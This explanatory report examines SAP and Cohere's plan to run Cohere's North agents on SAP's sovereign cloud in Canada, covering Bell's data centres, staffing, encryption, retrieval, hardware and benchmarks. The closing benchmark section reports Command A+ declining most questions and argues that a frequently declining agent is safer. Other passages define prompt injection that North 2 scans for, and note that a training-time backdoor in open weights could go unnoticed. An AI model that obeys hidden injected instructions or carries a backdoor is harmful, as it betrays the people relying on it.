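# The SAP and Cohere Partnership for Sovereign AI in Canada

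## The February 2026 announcement and the companies behind it

On 10 February 2026, the German software company SAP and the Canadian artificial intelligence company Cohere announced a plan to sell AI together in Canada. SAP's Canadian subsidiary would add North, Cohere's platform for building and running AI agents, to SAP's sovereign cloud in Canada, a computing service designed to keep data and operations within the country. SAP aimed the offer at the public sector, regulated industries and "critical industries" (SAP, 2026). These organisations hold data such as payroll files and health records, and many cannot freely send it to an AI service that someone else runs abroad.

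Sovereign AI means AI whose data, operation and supply a country or customer can control under its own law, though definitions differ. In February 2026, SAP and Cohere were selling it to a Canadian government that had not settled on a definition. Hemmadi (2026), in *SAP rolling out ‘sovereign’ cloud service on Bell’s AI infrastructure*, reported that day for the business news outlet The Logic that Ottawa was still working out what sovereignty means for technology, while foreign and domestic companies were already advertising their products as a way to achieve it.

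### SAP, business records and the cloud

SAP mainly sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which organisations use to manage their finance, purchasing, payroll and supply records. When a ministry buys a hundred laptops, its ERP system links the purchase order, the record of delivery, the invoice and the payment, so that the ministry doesn't pay for laptops that never arrived. SAP's leading ERP product is S/4HANA. According to SAP's *Global Company Information*, the company has more than 110,000 employees and took in €36.8 billion in 2025. Hemmadi reported that Canada's federal government already buys millions of dollars' worth of SAP software each year.

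Organisations used to run such software on their own machines ("on-premise"). Increasingly they rent it through the cloud, meaning computers, storage and software that a provider runs and customers use over a network. Customers can rent bare machines (infrastructure), tools for building applications (a platform), or finished applications. SAP's platform is the Business Technology Platform (BTP), which can give AI models access to SAP data. The largest providers of rented machines are called hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American. The Canadian government buys most of its cloud capacity from the largest US technology companies.

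A customer with sensitive records will naturally ask a cloud provider for data residency, which means that the data must be stored, and sometimes processed, in a given country. Residency is fairly easy to promise and to check, but it does not settle who can log in to the machines or whose courts can order the provider to hand over data. A sovereign cloud is supposed to keep staff and legal control inside the country as well, but the term guarantees very little beyond what the provider specifies.

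### Cohere, language models and agents

Cohere makes large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, code or instructions in reply to a prompt. A language model alone can draft a letter about a late invoice. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can look up the invoice, check it against the delivery record and carry out the next step in another program. Cohere's customers use its product North to build and run these agents on their own data.

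Cohere began in Toronto and sells to businesses and governments rather than to the public. It has grown a great deal since the SAP announcement. In October 2026 it was seeking C$7 billion from investors at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*), and the federal government committed to buying a stake of up to $1.6 billion (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*).

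Cohere's ties to Canada have changed somewhat over time. In 2023, SAP described it as having headquarters in San Francisco and Toronto. In September 2026, Cohere signed an agreement to combine with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. If regulators approve, the merged company will have more than 1,000 employees and twin headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters as a condition of the federal money.

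### What SAP and Cohere committed themselves to

The only concrete commitment in the February release is a soft one. SAP Canada "plans to integrate" North's agent functions into its ERP sovereign cloud environment in Canada. SAP was bolder in the headline, writing that the two companies were expanding their partnership "to Launch Sovereign AI Solutions Globally", starting with Canada. Someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that a product had gone on sale. SAP was also bolder in the sentence after the commitment, which describes the integration in the present tense as creating "a complete Sovereign AI Layer", even though by SAP's own wording it was still only planned.

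Other accounts from the same day differ on this point. Bell (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with SAP to host the cloud service in Bell's data centres and wrote that SAP Canada "is also integrating" Cohere's platform, which suggests that work was under way. The Canadian Press' wire story, *Bell signs with SAP Canada to establish sovereign cloud service* (2026), used the same wording. Hemmadi wrote that SAP "will" offer Cohere's tools. None of these accounts mentions a customer using the product, and SAP and Cohere's own release, which is the best evidence of what they were prepared to promise, describes only a plan.

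The term "Sovereign AI Layer" is capitalized like a product name, but SAP never defined it. From the surrounding text, it appears to mean North and the Cohere language models that power it, placed on top of the records in SAP's ERP system. Customers would get this without building and managing their own AI engineering environments.

The release also promises "full-stack" sovereign AI. A stack, in computing, is the pile of things that must all work for an application to run, from the building and the chips up to the program on the screen. The parts that SAP described in February were:

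- cloud infrastructure that people in Canada operate, to "elevated security standards";
- SAP's ERP applications and the data in them;
- Cohere's language models;
- the agents that customers run through North.

That is a good deal of the stack, and more than most AI vendors can offer a finance department, but it is only the upper part. SAP did not say who owns the buildings, who makes the processors or where the network equipment comes from. A cloud "fully operated in Canada" has staff who work in Canada, but it could still have a German owner and use imported hardware and software. The release covers data and operation, two of the three parts of the definition of sovereign AI, but hardly covers the third, supply.

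SAP and Cohere left out several facts that a buyer would want. They gave no launch date or price, and they named no customer, not even one running a trial. They did not say which version of Cohere's model would drive the agents, so an outsider could not look up its performance. They also did not identify the hardware, which largely determines the agents' speed and cost. They gave no second country or timetable for "worldwide, starting in Canada," an odd phrase because the same release cites earlier work in Europe. Such omissions are ordinary in a partnership announcement, but they make it hard to hold anyone to the plan.

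The omission with the largest consequences is the version of SAP's cloud, because SAP sells more than one thing under the name "sovereign". In November 2025 SAP listed four versions:

| Version | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| SAP Cloud Infrastructure (EU) | SAP's own network of European data centres |
| SAP Sovereign Cloud On-Site | SAP-operated equipment in a data centre that the customer owns or selects |
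| Selected hyperscalers | Global cloud providers, with added sovereignty features |
| Delos Cloud | Germany, for the German public sector |

The first and last are European offerings. Unless SAP built something new for Canada, the options were On-Site and a hyperscaler. The difference matters to a customer worried about foreign control, because with On-Site, SAP runs equipment in a building the customer chooses, while a hyperscaler version would run SAP's software on an American company's infrastructure. SAP has planned an arrangement of the second kind in Europe. Amazon's *AWS and SAP expand collaboration to advance digital sovereignty across Europe* describes the two companies' plan to offer SAP's sovereign cloud functions on Amazon's own European sovereign cloud. The SAP and Cohere release doesn't say which option North would use, but Bell's announcement names On-Site and mentions Canadian-hosted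 AI in the same environment, so SAP very probably had On-Site in mind for North too.

### How the partnership reached Canada

The relationship between the two companies began with an investment. Mastering SAP's *SAP Invests in Leading Generative AI innovators* (2023) reports that on 18 July 2023 SAP announced direct investments in three AI companies, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and the American company Anthropic. SAP did not disclose the amounts. The figure of more than US$1 billion in the same press release refers to funding for AI start-ups in general from Sapphire Ventures, an investment firm that SAP backs. SAP said it wanted an "open ecosystem", in which it would build the best outside models into its own products.

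In that statement, SAP praised Cohere because its software was not tied to any one cloud provider and could run in a customer's private cloud or on the customer's own site. The Canadian plan would be impossible without this, since a model that runs only on its maker's servers cannot run in someone else's sovereign cloud. In 2023, SAP used the words "sovereign" and "full-stack" for Aleph Alpha, and presented Cohere as a business AI company with a good record on security and privacy. Cohere was described in terms of sovereignty only later, and Aleph Alpha is now set to join it.

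The partnership reached SAP's products in May 2025, when Walter Sun, SAP's head of AI, wrote that SAP planned to offer Cohere's models in its generative AI hub, where customers choose a language model for applications they are building. The first would be Rerank, which reorders search results by how well they answer the question. SAP was still evaluating Embed, which turns text into numbers for searching by meaning, and Command, Cohere's family of text-writing models. SAP also expected to be among the first to offer a forthcoming Cohere model for multi-step reasoning. This step gave Cohere a way to reach SAP's customers, whose developers could pick its models from a menu that also included other companies' models. Sun mentioned regulated industries and privacy, but he did not present the arrangement as a matter of national control.

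On 27 November 2025, SAP introduced EU AI Cloud, a single name for its AI and sovereign cloud products in Europe. The launch followed a €20 billion programme of investment in European sovereign cloud services, according to Techzine's *SAP launches EU AI Cloud for Europe’s digital sovereignty*. Cohere's part grew from models to North, its whole agent platform, which SAP said "will be integrated" into BTP. This is a considerable change for customers, because programmers have to build a model into an application, whereas North is meant to be usable more or less as it comes. Cohere's position was not exclusive, since SAP also named OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI as partners whose models it would bring into BTP.

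The February 2026 plan extended the partnership to Canada and shifted the emphasis from BTP, the platform the companies had talked about in Europe, to the ERP system itself. The companies now talked about putting AI directly into the core applications that hold an organisation's most important records. SAP did not specify whether North would still reach those records through BTP, as in Europe.

Each announcement about the partnership describes the plan in the previous one as already carried out. In May 2025 SAP "planned" to offer Cohere's models. By November, according to TechDefused's *Cohere and SAP plan to deliver sovereign AI solutions in Europe*, the initial partnership had already "brought" such models to SAP's business customers. According to the same article, the companies planned to make North available on SAP's cloud in Europe and other regions, while Cohere (2025) used the present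 tense on its blog, writing that SAP "brings North to its Sovereign Cloud". Eleven weeks later, the Canadian release referred to the "previous integration" of Cohere's models and North into the EU AI Cloud and BTP. The work may well have been done in the meantime, but the change of tense is poor evidence of it, and the announcements that changed tense gave no customer or date of entry into service.

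### The reasons the companies gave

In its case for the Canadian offering, SAP says organisations have for years had to choose between the public cloud, where new technology arrives first, and their own machines, which felt safer. SAP built its sovereign cloud to end that choice, and Cohere's agents would now bring AI into it. Cathy Tough, who runs SAP Canada, claimed that the integration would remove "the operational burden" for customers. Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, had made the same argument for Europe in November, when he said that customers could have secure AI without becoming an AI engineering shop. The argument makes sense, because a provincial ministry or a mid-sized utility is unlikely to have people who can run a large language model on its own hardware. If it is not allowed to use a foreign service either, its realistic alternative is to go without.

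Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, called SAP a natural fit and spoke of letting organisations build agents "on their own terms". In November, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had pointed to the growing importance of AI sovereignty in European markets. Neither man dwelt on SAP's existing customers, who are probably the most obvious attraction for Cohere. A young company that wants to sell to governments can spend years getting through procurement, which SAP did long ago. SAP gets an AI product for clients who might otherwise refuse AI in the cloud. It had also invested in Cohere, the company it was recommending.

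To show that the need was urgent, SAP cited findings from its own report that 71 percent of organisations rely on data for investment decisions and 75 percent find incomplete data a significant challenge. It did not say how many organisations it surveyed or in which countries. The figures also support the product less well than SAP implied. An agent that can search several systems may help when records are scattered, but it will not find records that nobody entered. A customer with missing records would need to improve its record-keeping before adopting North.

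## SAP's sovereign cloud in Canada and Bell's data centres

SAP would be adding North to a service it already sells. SAP (2025) announced on 3 March that its sovereign cloud was generally available in Canada, meaning it was open to all customers rather than only testers. Customers could rent the Private Cloud Edition of S/4HANA, which gives each customer a separate copy of the ERP system. They could also rent BTP, SAP Analytics Cloud for reports and charts, and software for planning supply chains. SAP expected to add its programs for managing employees and contract workers later in the year.

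In March, SAP promised "in-country infrastructure" for the service but did not say who owned the buildings and machines. The owner depends on which of two versions a customer buys, and SAP did not say in its release about Cohere which version North would run in.

### SAP's four kinds of sovereignty

SAP promises four kinds of sovereignty with every version of its sovereign cloud. Martin Merz, who runs SAP's sovereign cloud business, and Jonathan Bletscher, who heads its cloud infrastructure, have described what each kind requires in all countries. SAP's *Raising the Bar*, an article for Canadian customers, gives the measures for Canada.

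| Kind | SAP's general measure | SAP's measure in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Store data in local data centres or approved countries | Store and process all customer data in Canada, and keep telemetry there |
| Operational | Let only cleared staff administer systems, either nationally approved people or nationals of an approved country | Use only SAP Canada employees who are physically in Canada and hold security credentials |
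| Legal | Use providers from the country itself or approved countries, and limit foreign ownership, control and influence | Comply fully with Canadian and provincial law |
| Technical | Host control planes locally, and separate systems through encryption or dedicated equipment | Isolate environments, encrypt data and control access |

The Canadian measures for data and staff are stricter than the general ones because they exclude the "approved countries". The promise about telemetry, the data a service produces about its own operation, such as error reports and login records, is also useful. An ordinary cloud service can keep a customer's files in Canada and still send telemetry abroad, where it may show who logged in, when, and to which system.

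The Canadian measures for law and technology are weaker. Every business in Canada has to obey Canadian law, so a promise to do so adds little, and it can't stop another country's law from applying. Merz and Bletscher's general measure is better because it concerns who owns and controls the provider. But they don't list the approved countries, so a Canadian buyer can't tell whether an American provider would pass. They also wrote that "foreign authorities" must mitigate the risks of foreign control, but presumably meant the provider.

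The general technical measure includes the control plane, the software that operators use to create, configure and shut down the machines in a cloud. Someone who commands the control plane can switch off a customer's payroll system without reading the payroll, so it matters where the control plane is and who runs it. *Raising the Bar* leaves it out and instead lists isolation, encryption and access controls, all of which a careful ordinary cloud provider would also offer.

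### Amazon's machines or SAP's own

The hyperscaler in the Canadian service is Amazon, which lists Canada among the countries where SAP's sovereign cloud has run on Amazon Web Services (AWS) since 2025. SAP did not offer the On-Site version until 2 September (SAP, 2025), so a Canadian customer who signed up in March was almost certainly renting SAP software on Amazon's machines.

SAP may be willing to use other American providers. SAP's *Cloud Architect*, a Toronto job posting from November 2025, describes a role presenting sovereign private clouds on AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and "SCI", evidently SAP's own infrastructure. But this only lists what a salesperson should be able to explain, and isn't evidence that SAP runs Canadian customers on Microsoft's or Google's machines.

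SAP now offers both versions in Canada, and On-Site runs in a data centre the customer chooses. In Germany and France, customers can also use SAP Cloud Infrastructure in data centres that SAP operates, but SAP does not offer this option in Canada.

The Canadian versions differ mainly in how much of the underlying infrastructure SAP is responsible for. The German technology report *AWS and SAP cooperate on sovereign cloud* (heise online) says that in the German AWS version, SAP operates only the applications and the platform (its cloud ERP and BTP), while Amazon looks after everything underneath. The Canadian version on AWS very probably works the same way. With On-Site, SAP provides and manages everything from the hardware up.

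Canadian customers also can't assume that the AWS version has the protections Amazon advertises in Europe. Amazon has promised that its European Sovereign Cloud will be separate from its existing regions and will have no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU. It made no such promise about Canada, where it says only that SAP's service is available "on AWS". SAP tells Canadians that its cloud runs on "fully in-country infrastructure", which can be true of Amazon's Canadian data centres even though an American company controls the machines.

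SAP offered little evidence at launch that On-Site works in practice. The customer in the September announcement was Toll Group, an Australian logistics company that had used SAP's sovereign cloud to build a purchasing marketplace for the Australian military. Toll has demanding security needs, but SAP did not say that Toll was using On-Site. *SAP Sovereign Cloud On-Site*, an assessment by the consultancy IN4MD Service, welcomed the product but noted that many details were still unclear.

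### The memorandum with Bell

On-Site has to be installed in a data centre, and SAP isn't offering one of its own in Canada. A large bank or a defence department may already have a suitable one, but a small provincial agency probably doesn't. Bell could provide it. Under its February 2026 memorandum of understanding with SAP, Bell would contribute data centres, a national network and computing from Bell AI Fabric, its network of AI data centres. SAP would contribute On-Site and its Canadian operations team. The two companies would sell the combined service to governments and regulated industries.

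This would change what On-Site means for a customer. In September, Merz had promoted it as SAP equipment "directly within customers' own facilities", where the customer controls physical access to the machines. In a Bell data centre, Bell would control access instead of the customer. Many public bodies will still prefer to trust a Canadian telecommunications company with the building rather than Amazon.

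A memorandum of understanding normally records what companies intend to do before they agree on a contract. It may include a few binding clauses, such as those on confidentiality, but it seldom obliges anyone to build or buy anything. Bell gave no sign that this one is different. Its announcement contains no investment figure, site or opening date, and Wealth Professional's *Bell to develop sovereign cloud platform* noted that the companies had not disclosed financial terms or a launch timeline.

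Bell carefully said that the companies "aim to deliver" the cloud, which "is intended to help ensure" that sensitive data remain in Canada, shielded from access under foreign law. The Canadian Press reported more firmly that the companies "will establish" the service, so its readers would have had little reason to think that Bell and SAP might still withdraw.

Bell's announcement ends by cautioning investors that "there can be no assurance" of the expected benefits. Listed companies attach similar warnings to almost any plan, so the warning alone is not a sign of doubt. The assumptions listed beside it are more informative. Bell assumed that it would have enough equipment, labour and capital, and that there would be enough demand from Canadian organisations and the public sector for Canadian cloud and AI services, so it seems to have been counting on customers it had not yet signed.

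Judging by the same announcement, SAP was most likely still planning to integrate North, as SAP wrote, and not already doing so, as Bell wrote. Bell quoted Cohere's Francois Chadwick in it as "looking forward to collaborating", and he spoke of barriers that the companies "will remove".

Bell AI Fabric also has a deal with Cohere that doesn't involve SAP. According to *Bell Canada to build sovereign AI platform at Merritt data centre*, a summary on the website Rallies, Bell would provide space and connectivity at its site in Merritt, British Columbia. The Canadian manufacturer Hypertec would supply servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. BUZZ HPC would provide the cloud software, and Cohere would run its models on it. A statement that Cohere runs "on Bell" could therefore refer to either this arrangement or the one with SAP, which use different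 cloud software managed by different companies.

### From the building to the applications

The table below gives the likely division of work in each version. The AWS column assumes that SAP and Amazon divide the work in Canada as they do in Germany. The On-Site column describes the plan in the memorandum.

| Layer | On AWS | On-Site with Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Amazon | Bell |
| Network | Amazon | Bell |
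| Servers | Amazon | SAP, possibly with Bell |
| Cloud software | Amazon | SAP |
| SAP applications and BTP | SAP | SAP |
| Operating staff | Amazon for the machines, SAP Canada for SAP's software | SAP Canada for the cloud, presumably Bell for the building |
| Encryption keys | In Canada, holder unspecified | In Canada, holder unspecified |

Bell has not said how many data centres its service would use. If a flood or fire destroys one site, a sovereign cloud needs a second in the same country to avoid staying offline or sending data abroad. SAP's German cloud has three independent zones in separate data centres, connected by fibre that SAP owns. In Canada, the fibre would be Bell's. SAP's German security certificates don't help a Canadian buyer assess Bell's sites, because the latest covers only the physical operation of SAP's own buildings around Walldorf.

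SAP and Bell both appear to be supplying servers. SAP says that On-Site includes the hardware, while Bell says that Bell AI Fabric will contribute "compute", which usually means servers and their processors. SAP may be supplying ordinary servers for the ERP system and Bell the GPUs for AI. That would make sense, because a large language model practically requires GPUs, while an ERP system doesn't. This is only a guess, but the actual arrangement would affect who repairs the machines that run North and who decides when to replace them.

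The cloud software, which lets customers rent portions of a pool of servers, is the layer where On-Site differs most from the AWS version. On AWS this software belongs to Amazon, and outsiders can't inspect most of it. On-Site uses SAP Cloud Infrastructure, which SAP has built from open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and change. According to Wikipedia's *SAP Cloud Infrastructure*, the main ones are OpenStack, which manages the machines, storage and networks, and Kubernetes, which distributes applications across the machines. The customer is buying a managed service, so if SAP withdrew, it would have neither the staff nor the access to take over this layer at short notice, though another company could in theory learn to run it.

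The two versions look much alike above the cloud software. SAP makes and runs the applications, and advertises that the sovereign cloud keeps receiving new functions and updates from its global product line. This appeals to most customers, since older private systems tend to fall years behind. It also makes the Canadian service depend on code from a company headquartered in Germany. The staff in Toronto can install or delay updates, but they can't write a new version of S/4HANA if the updates stop.

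### The people who run it, and SAP NS2

SAP's job postings show what "Canadian-operated" involves from day to day. *Expert Basis Engineer*, from February 2025, describes a job in the Toronto office patching and upgrading customers' systems, planning capacity and preparing for disaster recovery. Applicants had to be Canadian citizens or to have held permanent residence for at least five years, so that they could get a security clearance. *Senior DevOps Engineering Specialist*, from November 2025, includes shift work and on-call duty around the clock.

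These engineers also work with the rest of SAP. The November posting is for someone who can work with experts "across different time zones", and it refers to "global interactions with SAP entities". This doesn't contradict SAP's promise, since an engineer in Toronto can ask a colleague in Germany for advice without giving that colleague a login. But SAP's public descriptions of the Canadian service don't cover what the colleague may see during a difficult repair, for example in a log file or on a shared screen.

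SAP says that everyone who operates and supports "the customer environment" is an employee of SAP Canada and works in Canada. In the AWS version, if Amazon runs the underlying machines, as it does in Germany, SAP's promise can't cover the Amazon employees who do that work.

SAP National Security Services (SAP NS2), a US subsidiary that SAP set up to serve American government agencies and defence contractors, used to have a larger role in SAP's cloud service for the Canadian government. In an undated announcement, SAP NS2 reported that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal government's cyber security authority, had assessed S/4HANA Private Cloud Edition for Protected B data. SAP NS2 described this ERP service as "managed by SAP NS2" but did not explain what managing it involved or where the staff worked.

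SAP NS2 very probably no longer has this role. By March 2025, SAP was saying that SAP Canada employees managed operations. When the Canadian cyber centre completed another assessment that July, SAP (2025) called the service SAP Sovereign Cloud Canada. In November, SAP (2025) announced that SAP Canada itself had registered in the Controlled Goods Program, through which the federal government regulates who may handle military goods and related technical data. SAP's product page now lists SAP NS2 only under the United States.

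SAP NS2 currently says that all its team members are US citizens located in the United States and that it keeps all customer data there. It could not run the Canadian service on those terms without breaking SAP's promises to Canadian customers.

The date of the change is less clear. According to the February 2025 job posting, SAP had "recently decided to combine and harmonize" its sovereign cloud offerings in one business unit, and the Canadian work may have moved then. A cautious buyer could still ask SAP to confirm in the contract that SAP NS2 no longer has access, since tools and support arrangements sometimes outlast a reorganisation.

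### Encryption keys

SAP says that the data, workloads and "cryptographic controls" for its Canadian service always remain within Canadian jurisdiction. That statement covers where the keys needed to read encrypted data are kept, but not who holds them. A customer that holds the keys can lock SAP out by withdrawing them, but if SAP holds them, the customer has to trust it to refuse anyone who asks for access.

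SAP offers Data Custodian for customers who want to manage their own encryption keys. SAP (2024) reports that the AWS version completed a Canadian government security assessment in January 2024. In its descriptions of the sovereign cloud in Canada, SAP doesn't say whether the service includes Data Custodian or whether Data Custodian works with On-Site.

Encryption keys are most useful against someone who gets hold of stored data, such as a technician who removes a disk from an Amazon or Bell data centre. They help less while the system is running, because S/4HANA has to decrypt salaries to calculate a month's payroll, and the decrypted salaries normally sit in the server's memory during the calculation. Cohere's agents would need to read the same records, so the machines that run its models would also have to handle decrypted data.

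## Cohere's models and how agents would work on SAP records

SAP and Cohere did not say in their February 2026 announcement which of Cohere's models would work on Canadian customers' records. The most likely candidate is now Command A+, which Cohere released on 20 May. It still appears to be Cohere's main general-purpose language model. The site menu on Cohere's 4 December article, *Sovereign AI in Germany*, lists Command as the company's family of text-generating models and shows no successor.

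Cohere's *Release Notes* describe Command A+ as the last of the Command A family, so the next flagship will probably have another name. Cohere has started naming models after its agent platform, North. North Mini Code, from June, writes software, and North Small Translate translates. A customer who finds "North" in a contract may therefore need to check whether it means the platform or a model.

### Cohere's software in late 2026

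Command A+ accepts text and images and produces text. It can take in 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, or about 190 pages, according to *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, the technical description that Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, published with the model. Its 48 languages include English and French but no Indigenous language of Canada. It can attach citations that link a figure in its answer to the tool result the figure came from, which helps finance staff trace the number.

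Three smaller models help it find information:

| Model | Released | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | August 2026 | Turns scanned pages, tables and forms into structured text |
| Embed 5 | September 2026 | Turns text and images into numbers for searching by meaning |
| Rerank 5 | October 2026 | Scores search results by how well they answer a question |

North is the program that employees would use. An employee describes a task in a chat window, and North gives a language model the tools and documents for the task and runs the steps. Cohere opened North to all customers in August 2025 and released North 2 on 5 October 2026 with a rebuilt "harness", the software that passes information between the model and its tools. Riley (2026) reported in *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* that North 2 runs multi-step tasks without supervision and stops for a human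 at steps that need sign-off.

North 2 also lets agents keep information between sessions and search shared document libraries. Employees can share the agents they build, so a whole department may use an invoice agent that one clerk set up.

Administrators therefore need a good deal of control, and *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* (Kerner, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. In North 2, they can decide who uses which model, cap spending and follow activity down to the individual agent. They can also restrict an agent to authorised actions and send critical decisions to a person. North 2 scans prompts and answers for personal information and for prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material the agent processes.

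These descriptions come mostly from Cohere. The company gave Kerner no performance benchmarks for North 2, and Paul Teyssier, one of its vice-presidents, told him that applications are harder to benchmark than models. That is true, but buyers still have no figure for how often the scanning catches a hidden instruction.

*North 2*, Cohere's launch announcement, says the platform can run in a cloud, on the customer's premises or on an "air-gapped" network, which has no outside connection. North also works with other companies' models, so a customer could keep it and replace Command A+.

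### How an agent searches documents

Suppose an official asks about her department's rules for paying a disputed invoice. Cohere did not train Command A+ on the department's rulebook, so North has to find the right passage and add it to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. Parse converts scanned pages into text, and other software cuts the text into passages. Embed then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the vector for "late payment" is close to the one for "overdue invoice" even though the phrases share no words. The system stores the vectors in an index.

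When the question arrives, Embed also turns it into a vector, and the search software fetches the nearest vectors in the index. Cosine similarity, a common measure of nearness, multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds the products, and divides the total by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage about disputed invoices is (0.6, 0.8), and a passage about parking permits is (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The passage about invoices scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the one about parking scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

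This kind of search is fast but rough, because Embed compresses each passage into a vector before any question is asked. It can also miss exact strings such as invoice numbers. The usual remedy is to gather candidates by both vector and keyword search, then have a second model reorder them and filter out the irrelevant ones, as 李 (2026) explains in *Cohere 推出 Rerank 5 重排模型* on the Chinese news site DoNews. Rerank processes the question and each candidate together, so it can distinguish a rule about disputed invoices from one that only mentions them. This takes more computing per document, so Rerank works on a shortlist instead of the whole archive. Command A+ then receives the question with the best passages and writes an answer from them.

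Rerank 5 can now pick out the relevant passages within a long document, and its scores are now comparable from one question to the next, according to Cohere's *Introducing Rerank 5* (2026). A score of about 0.5 should mean that a document has an even chance of being useful, so an agent can report that it found nothing instead of answering from an irrelevant page. In a test that 李 describes, agents using Cohere's new search tools answered 52 percent of questions correctly, compared with 39 percent using plain keyword search, and used up to 41 percent fewer tokens.

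The customer can choose between a stronger and a cheaper version of each search model. Cohere's *Introducing Embed 5* (2026) says that the model's two versions, Pro and Fast, produce compatible vectors. A ministry could index its archive with Pro and then run everyday searches with Fast, without reprocessing millions of pages.

Retrieval works well for contracts, policies and letters, but not for finding every overdue invoice above C$10,000. Similarity in meaning can't test whether an amount exceeds a limit, and a search that returns only the 20 best matches will miss any other overdue invoices. A database query can select exactly the invoices that meet the conditions. Rerank can also score structured records, but ranking invoices by relevance doesn't select all those that meet a condition. An agent working on SAP records would therefore need retrieval for documents and database queries for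 accounting records.

### Private deployment and the memory it needs

A trained language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and software that calculates with them. Private deployment means installing that file on machines that the customer or its provider controls. In the Canadian plan, these would be machines in SAP's sovereign cloud, possibly in a Bell data centre. The customer's prompts can then stay on those machines, whereas a customer who uses a model over the internet sends every prompt to whoever runs it.

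Cohere has made this easier by publishing the weights of Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, change and redistribute the model. Installed weights would also keep working if Cohere stopped serving a customer. However, North is a commercial product, so a customer with the model would not necessarily have the platform.

Cohere's claim in its press release that open weights mean "zero hidden backdoors" goes too far (Cohere, 2026). Anyone can inspect the weights, but nobody can yet work out from them how the model will behave on every possible input, so a backdoor planted during training could go unnoticed. Cohere's claim that a private deployment sends no data outside is much easier to check, because the customer can monitor the network.

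The size of the weights file determines how much hardware a customer needs. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, so at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, its weights take up 436 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill five chips and part of a sixth.

Quantization shrinks the file by storing each number less precisely. The table compares the sum with Cohere Labs' minimum chip counts for the H100 and for Nvidia's newer B200, which has roughly 180 GB of memory.

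| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Weights | H100s to hold the weights | Cohere's minimum, H100 | Cohere's minimum, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 436 GB | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 218 GB | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 109 GB | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Cohere's minimums are sometimes higher than the sum because engineers usually split a model evenly over two, four or eight chips, and because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Longer documents and more simultaneous users increase the memory needed for text.

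Cohere Labs recommends the 4-bit version for most uses and reports "negligible differences" in quality between the three versions. Rounding is especially risky for a model that reasons at length, because small errors build up over thousands of tokens. Cohere therefore rounded only part of the model to 4 bits and trained the smaller version to imitate the full one. Because the rest was not rounded to 4 bits, the actual file is somewhat larger than 109 GB, which would leave two H100s with less than 51 GB free for the users' text.

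Command A+ is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains 128 small networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that always runs. Only about 25 billion parameters are active at a time (24 billion, according to the press release). This reduces computation but not memory use, because all the experts have to stay loaded when the next token may need different ones.

Two H100s is a modest requirement compared with that of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese competitor Moonshot. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, its weights would take up 1,400 GB, which would require 18 H100s. Cohere's search models add little to the total memory its models need. Parse has 2.3 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it needs 4.6 GB, which matches the size Cohere gives.

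These are minimums for one working copy. A department with thousands of employees would need several copies, and at least one more at a second site if it wanted the agents to keep running after a fire at the first.

### How Command A+ compares with other models

Command A+ is a weak model by the standards of late 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the fifth version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, 60 percent of the score depends on private questions or answers, so developers can't easily train their models on the test.

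| Model | Developer | Public weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | No | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Yes | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Yes | 32 |
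| Command A+ | Cohere (Canada) | Yes | 6 |

The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the scores for Haiku, DeepSeek and GLM come from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Artificial Analysis' *Command A+* lists the score of 6 and a median of 23 for large models with public weights. Cohere's model is therefore far behind both the American leaders and the Chinese models that a customer could install in the same way.

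A much higher score from launch day is still in circulation. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) gave the model 37, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, on an earlier version of the index with different tests. The 37 is therefore not comparable with the scores in the table, and the fall from 37 to 6 does not mean that the model got worse.

The index is an imperfect guide for a finance department, since half of it covers coding and science. Cohere argues that it built the model for the work businesses do on tight computing budgets, rather than for standard benchmarks. The May results offer some support for this. Command A+ came first on one measure, declining 86 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. But it answered only 9 percent of all the questions correctly, so out of 100 it got 9 right and about 13 wrong, and declined the other 78. An agent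 that often declines to answer is safer with public money than one that guesses, although officials may stop using it.

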